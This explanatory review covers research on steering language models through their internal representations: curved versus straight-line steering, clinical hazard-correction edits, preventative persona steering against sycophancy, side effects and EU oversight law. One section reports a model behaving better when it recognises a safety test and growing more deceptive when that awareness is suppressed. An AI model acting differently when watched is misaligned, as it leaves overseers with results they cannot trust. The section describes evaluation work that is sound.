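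Suppose the days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. The midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre and between 0.81 and 1.22 from each of the seven days, so it isn't close to any of them. The midpoint along the circle lies between Tuesday and Wednesday, 0.45 from each.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared the two paths in the real model. They averaged the representations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve s(u) through the seven averages, where u is the position along the curve. If h₀ and h₁ are the start and end points, and u₀ and u₁ their positions on the curve, the two paths are

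$$\text{line: } (1-t)\,h_0 + t\,h_1 \qquad\qquad \text{curve: } s\big((1-t)\,u_0 + t\,u_1\big)$$

The researchers replaced the model's representation with each of 50 points along each path from one day (t = 0) to the other (t = 1), and recorded the probabilities of the possible answers. Along the curve, probability moved through the days in order, while along the line it jumped between days that aren't neighbours. Near the middle of some of the straight paths, words unrelated to the task had a higher combined probability than any single answer.

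To measure this, they also fitted a curve through the model's normal answer probabilities and calculated how far each path's answers deviated from it. Smaller deviations mean more natural answers.

| Task | Straight line | Curve |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

They then worked backwards, searching for representations that would make the answers change in the natural order. For weekdays, the resulting path matched the fitted curve with an R² of 0.77 (1 would be a perfect match), compared with 0.42 for the straight line. For ages, the figures were only 0.47 and 0.24. The shape of the representations therefore affects the answers, though the fitted curve doesn't capture the whole relationship.

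Both paths have the same endpoints, so following the curve doesn't help a user who only wants the answer "Thursday". The curve helps when the steps in between matter, such as when a user wants to raise an age gradually. It can also keep two attributes separate. In a task where words stood for positions on a 5 × 5 grid, a curved surface let the researchers move the position sideways with little effect on its height.

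The method requires knowing a concept's possible values and their order, and having examples of each value. In the language tasks, the answer was also a single word that named the value. Wurgaft and colleagues haven't tested passages of text or abstract concepts such as refusing a request. They suggest that curved representations explain the weaknesses of straight-line steering in general, but their experiments don't establish this for topics like those in AxBench. Football, for instance, has no obvious sequence of values for a curve to follow.

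### Finding a control or training one in

The main argument for steering a finished model is that it costs little. Wu and colleagues spent less than $0.00006 per example, so 144 examples for a new concept cost less than a cent. Training one of the SAEs in the random-baseline study took about 12 hours on one graphics processor. To build concepts in, as Guide Labs did, developers have to choose a list of them beforehand and train a whole model. Post-hoc steering works on any model with open weights, including models more capable than Steerling-8B, and a user can add a concept at any time. Someone who can only send text to a company's model can't edit its activations, but can still write a prompt.

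The argument for building controls in during training is that the user doesn't have to guess whether the model uses them. A strict concept bottleneck guarantees that it does, whereas a user steering with a direction found after training has to test each concept and find a suitable strength. The advantage shrinks when the trained model can reach the answer without the control, for example through Steerling-8B's unnamed concepts and residual, or through the second copies that remained outside Ye and Cui's reserved flags.

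When Klys and colleagues compared glasses edits, training for control worked much better, although most of the gain came from having labels during training. In Kulkarni and colleagues' experiment, the trained concepts steered less well than the best features the SAE found by itself. But they added their bottleneck to an already trained image encoder, so the experiment doesn't test a model that learned to use named concepts from the start.

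For language models, neither AxBench nor the tests of Steerling-8B settles the question. AxBench includes no model with concepts built in. In testing Steerling-8B, Madsen and colleagues didn't steer an ordinary model of the same size for comparison. Their best steering score, 1.148, can't be compared directly with the 0.239 for the difference-in-means method in AxBench, because it comes from different concepts and a different judge and doesn't include a rating for following instructions.

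A fair test would train two models on the same text, one with a concept module and one without, then compare steering and prompting on both for the same concepts. It should also steer the ordinary model with directions trained as in ReFT-r1. That method more than doubled the steering score of the difference in means without changing the model's weights, so some of the benefit of training may come from learning the steering directions rather than from building the model for control.

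## Does this control help when a model is in real use?

Steering a story towards football leaves room for error, because many different stories would be acceptable. In real use, a model has to get particular cases right, and an edit that corrects one mistake must not cause others.

The people involved also want different things from this control. A patient who writes to a clinic about a severe allergic reaction needs the right answer to that message. Basu, Patel and colleagues attempted this kind of correction in *Interpretability without actionability* (March 2026). An organisation that runs a model may want to change how it answers everyone. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) gives concision, refusal and helpfulness as examples of behaviour that steering can adjust without retraining. The developer may want to know whether a model behaves well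 only because it has recognised a test. Anthropic faced this question with its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

Normally, only the developer can retrain the model, and the patient has no access to it. A clinic that rents a model has only the controls the developer offers, and a clinic that runs an open model may lack the data or money to fine-tune it. An edit made while the model runs takes effect immediately, and the clinic can switch the edit off.

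### Correcting missed emergencies

Basu and colleagues tested the models on 400 short cases. A doctor wrote half, and the other half were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Three doctors judged that 144 cases contained a hazard, such as an allergic emergency, a dangerous combination of drugs or a threat to a patient's privacy. The researchers asked the models whether each case needed action and, if so, what kind. A program counted a hazard as detected if the answer contained a phrase from a fixed list, such as "call 911" or "call your doctor".

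Before any edit, Steerling-8B, the model with named concepts built in, detected 51 of the hazards (35%). It also raised false alarms on 78 of the 256 harmless cases (30%), so it barely distinguished them from hazards. Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary model trained to follow instructions, detected 65 hazards (45%) and raised 40 false alarms (16%).

The researchers then tried four ways of correcting the missed hazards. In Steerling-8B, they picked 20 concepts for each case and overwrote those concepts' activations at every token. They tried five fixed values from 0 to 1, as well as levels typical of detected hazards. They also overwrote random concepts for comparison.

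Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 14 of Qwen and found 3,695 features associated with hazards. They set the 20 most strongly associated features to their average level in detected hazards, and then to twice that level.

The other two methods are nearly the same edit. If m₁ is Qwen's average vector for detected hazards and m₀ its average for missed ones, both methods replace the last token's vector h by

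$$h + \alpha\,\frac{m_1 - m_0}{\|m_1 - m_0\|}$$

One does this at layer 22, which the researchers chose with the *logit lens*. This technique applies the model's output layer to an earlier layer's vector to see which words the vector makes most likely. The other does it at layer 23, where a linear probe predicted hazards best.

The table counts only hazards. The figures for Steerling-8B cover the 132 hazards in the doctor-written cases.

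| Edit | Missed hazards fixed | Correct detections broken |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B, chosen concepts set to 0 | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling-8B, chosen concepts set to a high but normal level | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
| Steerling-8B, random concepts set to 0 | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, layer 22, α = 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Qwen, layer 22, α = 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
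| Qwen, layer 23, α = 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, layer 23, α = 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Qwen, random direction, α = 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen, random direction, α = 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

In Steerling-8B, the edits introduced more errors than they corrected, and editing the chosen concepts did no better than editing random ones. Much of this may be chance, because the model's original answers were partly random. It originally detected 36% of the doctor-written hazards. If each hazard had a 36% chance of detection every time, asking again without any edits would fix about 30 of the 85 misses and lose about 30 of the 47 detections. The study included no unedited rerun, so it can't separate the effect of the edits from this randomness.

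The sparse autoencoder surprisingly had no effect at all. Basu and colleagues replaced the model's vector with the autoencoder's reconstruction, and an imperfect reconstruction should change at least a few answers even if the features are unedited. They suggest that later layers compensated for the edit, but the edit may not have reached the model properly. The autoencoder was also poorly trained, with 62,662 token vectors for 16,384 features, fewer than four per feature.

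Strong edits along the averaged direction did best, and the random direction did much worse at α = 5, so the direction seems to matter. But the researchers calculated the averaged direction from the same hazards they used to test it. They also don't report how many harmless cases became false alarms, so an edit that made Qwen tell everybody to call a doctor would count as fixing all 79 misses and breaking nothing.

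### How the phrase list affects the results

The prompt described the message as passed on by a care coordinator, so an answer might sensibly say "contact the patient's healthcare provider", but the phrase list didn't include this wording. With a better list, Qwen's count of detected hazards rose from 65 to 105, so about half of its apparent misses were counting errors. Steerling-8B's count rose only from 51 to 62, and its false alarms rose from 78 to 85.

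Basu and colleagues say that the original list doesn't bias the effects of the edits, because they used the same list before and after each edit. But an edit could change "contact the patient's healthcare provider" to "call your doctor" and count as a correction, although the advice is the same. The averaged direction came from comparing answers that matched the list with answers that didn't, so it may partly represent word choice.

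### What the probes could read

Linear probes on Qwen's representations distinguished hazardous cases from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.954 to 0.982, depending on the layer. Basu and colleagues compare the highest AUROC with Qwen's detection rate of 45% and describe a gap of 53 percentage points between the information in the model's representations and its behavior.

These two numbers aren't comparable, because a detection rate depends on the threshold for raising an alarm and an AUROC doesn't. The best probe's accuracy was about 96%, and Qwen's was about 70%. The probe had an advantage, though, because it learned the doctors' standard from labelled cases, while Qwen received only a general instruction.

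The probe may have been able to separate the cases by writing style, without recognising hazards. Of the 144 hazards, 132 came from the doctor-written cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages. A classifier that only recognised who had written a case would be right 80% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.83. Probes on the first layer, where the model has processed the words very little, reached an AUROC of 0.96. Testing the probes separately on the doctor-written cases and the real messages would show how much they rely on writing style.

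If the probes perform well in such a test, they could be useful without any edit. Basu and colleagues suggest using a probe as an alarm that sends doubtful cases to a person. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (*Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, 2026) argue that researchers should judge interpretability by the decisions and interventions it enables outside the field. An alarm that led doctors to catch more emergencies would meet that standard. But only 12 of the real messages contained a hazard, too few to show how well the alarm would work in a clinic.

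### Which Steerling-8B, and which concepts?

The study used the base model that Guide Labs released in February 2026. Guide Labs notes in *Steering Interpretable Language Models* that this model had no instruction training, which may explain why it did so poorly at the task. Guide Labs' product Clarity uses a later version with instruction training, but the clinical results don't cover that version.

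Basu and colleagues also used a different steering method from the developer's. They overwrote activations in the concept module, whereas Madsen and colleagues add a concept's vector in earlier layers. Overwriting is reasonable to test, but a poor result with it doesn't establish how well adding the vector would work.

The paper wrongly describes the 33,732 concepts as medical. *Atlas* (Monson, Azim and Adebayo, 2025) describes the same library as covering science, technology, philosophy, medicine and law, and only about 2,700 of the concepts (8%) are medical. That may still be enough for many of the cases, but Steerling-8B is not a specialised medical model.

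The choice of concepts was probably a bigger problem. The researchers chose the 20 concepts whose average activation differed most between detected and missed hazards, in either direction, often with only a few examples of each kind of hazard. They didn't ask a doctor to choose concepts by name, such as "drug interaction" for a case about two medicines. The chosen concepts averaged 0.053 in detected hazards and 0.051 in missed ones, so they barely distinguished the two. Setting them to 0 was only a small change, while setting them to 1 took them far above 0.63, the highest activation of any concept in any case.

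Basu and colleagues also note that 99.92% of the activations were below 0.01 and conclude that the concepts contribute very little to the model's computation. But few concepts in such a large library apply to any one message, and the remaining 0.08% is still about 27 concepts per case.

The study gives little reason to trust these edits in a clinic. Its evidence that such edits can't work is also weaker than its title suggests, because Steerling-8B had almost no skill at the task and no doctor had chosen the concepts used in the test.

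### Keeping a trait out during fine-tuning

A developer can use steering to prevent a problem before anybody uses the model. In 2025, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues, working with Anthropic, introduced *persona vectors*, which are steering vectors for character traits such as sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with or flattering the user. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an automatic procedure starts from a written description of the trait and computes the vector as a difference in means. A developer can use the vector to monitor the trait, or subtract the vector to suppress the trait in a finished model.

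In *preventative steering*, the developer adds the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards, so that the weights learn less of the trait. Suppose fitting the training texts requires a sycophancy level of 5 and the model starts at 0. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they produce all 5. If the vector adds 3 throughout training, the weights only have to produce 2, and the model's level is 2 once the vector is removed.

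In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested this on three open models. They fine-tuned the models on texts that display sycophancy or *hallucination* (inventing facts). Without steering, this raised the models' scores for the trait from 4–34% to 89–100%. The table shows the scores with the strongest steering they tried. The last two columns show the share of harmful requests in the HarmBench safety test that the models answered after the hallucination training.

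| Model | Sycophancy, steered | Hallucination, steered | Harmful requests answered, no steering | Harmful requests answered, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

Steering lowered both traits in every model, but only Llama's sycophancy fell below half. The models' general knowledge hardly suffered, as their accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, changed by at most 2.1 percentage points in any series as the strength varied. The experiment was a severe test of steering because the training texts were meant to teach the trait, while a developer's own data would usually contain much less of it. A stronger vector might also have lowered the traits further. Tang and colleagues stopped at a strength of 3, and in the experiments for *Inoculation Adapters*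 (2026), a strength of 5 worked better than 1.

Safety behaviour changed much more than hallucination did. Tang and colleagues suggest that the hallucination texts weakened the models' refusals and that steering mainly counteracted this damage. Sycophancy training had done less damage, and steering had small and inconsistent effects after it. On Qwen2.5-14B, for example, the HarmBench result stayed at 48% and the result on a second safety test improved from 67% to 61%, but on a third test the share of unsafe requests answered rose from 42% to 59%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some smaller differences may be noise.

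### Editing a model in order to test it

Anthropic also edits representations to find out how a model behaves. A model that recognises a safety test might behave better than it would in ordinary use, making the results too favourable. To check for this, the developer can look for the model's internal representation of being tested, weaken it while the model runs and repeat the test.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) reports such experiments with scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave and with longer audits. Anthropic used the approach again for Claude Mythos Preview. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* explains that the company looks for awareness of a test that the model doesn't express. According to akulakov's *Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning*, this occurred in about 29% of test sessions. When Anthropic inhibited the representations,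 the model cooperated somewhat more with misuse and was slightly more deceptive.

Weakening a model's awareness that it is being tested is useful even if nobody would want the edited model in a product. The result suggests that the ordinary tests had made the model look a little better than it was. But the edit may also disturb something else, such as the model's caution. Comparing it with equally large edits in unrelated directions helps show whether the model's behavior changed because it was less aware of the test or because of such a side effect.

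### Side effects on other behaviour

Steering one behaviour often changes others. Ong and colleagues steered three open models and could reliably strengthen or weaken 47 to 52 behaviours in each. Another language model rated the answers from 1 to 4 on each of 67 behaviours. For every pair of behaviours, the researchers fitted a straight line to show how the rating of one changed with the strength of steering for the other. If the slope is −0.1 and the usable strengths span 4, the rating falls by 0.4 over that range.

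Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The typical significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, while random directions changed ratings by about 0.007. Most of the variation followed one pattern: answers became either longer and more helpful or shorter and plainer. An organisation that only wants concise answers may therefore also get less explanation and less initiative.

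Developers sometimes check for side effects by measuring the angle between two steering directions. This check failed with Shen and colleagues' faces. Ong and colleagues found that steering one model towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The angle can't predict such opposite effects, because it is the same whichever direction the user adds. In 18% to 26% of the pairs with significant effects both ways, the two effects had opposite signs. Measures based on similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects, and a small overlap with the refusal direction was no evidence that steering was safe.

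A more successful method estimates how an added direction changes as it passes through later layers, then applies a probe for each behaviour. It needs no steered answers, and it correctly predicted whether a major side effect would strengthen or weaken a behaviour in 68% to 78% of cases. A clinic could use these predictions to decide what to test first, but would still need to run the tests.

Steering can also damage an answer as a whole. When Tang and colleagues subtracted the hallucination vector from the original Llama model, its answers' coherence fell to 40% at the highest strength, though it stayed above 89% in their other tests of this kind. Ong and colleagues cite several studies in which steering towards harmless goals, such as a particular style, weakened refusals of harmful requests.

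Potential users of steering also see risks in it. In *From Attribution to Action* (2026), seven of eight participants named at least one. Three worried about effects on other parts of the model, and one warned against using steering in safety-critical settings without guarantees of robustness. Another asked for a global score to show whether a local repair was worth its wider effects.

An edit may also stop working after further fine-tuning. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering* (2026) covers steering that developers have built into a model's weights. The changes to the weights remained after fine-tuning, even in some models whose behaviour had returned to what it was before steering. An organisation that adapts a steered model should therefore test its behaviour again.

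### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of *high-risk* systems, including those that assess whether people are creditworthy. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as amended to July 2026, says that people must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, they must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
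- remain aware that they may rely on its output too readily
- interpret the output correctly, for example with the tools available
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

None of these duties refers to a model's representations. The bank employee can reverse a refusal by approving the loan, without changing anything inside the network. The company that supplies the system must build oversight measures into it where this is technically feasible, specify measures for the organisation that uses it, or do both. Controlling representations is therefore one possible way to comply, but the law does not require it. Article 14 is strictest for remote biometric identification, and there too the check is on the output, because two competent people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

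Named concepts could still help with the duties to interpret a model's output and avoid relying on it too readily. In Bogani and colleagues' study, seeing the concepts helped people judge emails that the model got wrong, though being able to edit the concepts added little.

According to *Article 14*, an independent online edition of the text, the oversight duties apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring. They apply from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by Annex I, which concerns regulated products such as medical devices. Basu and colleagues want regulators to demand evidence that interpretability tools help people find and correct errors. Article 14 requires effective oversight but doesn't prescribe a test for the tools people use.
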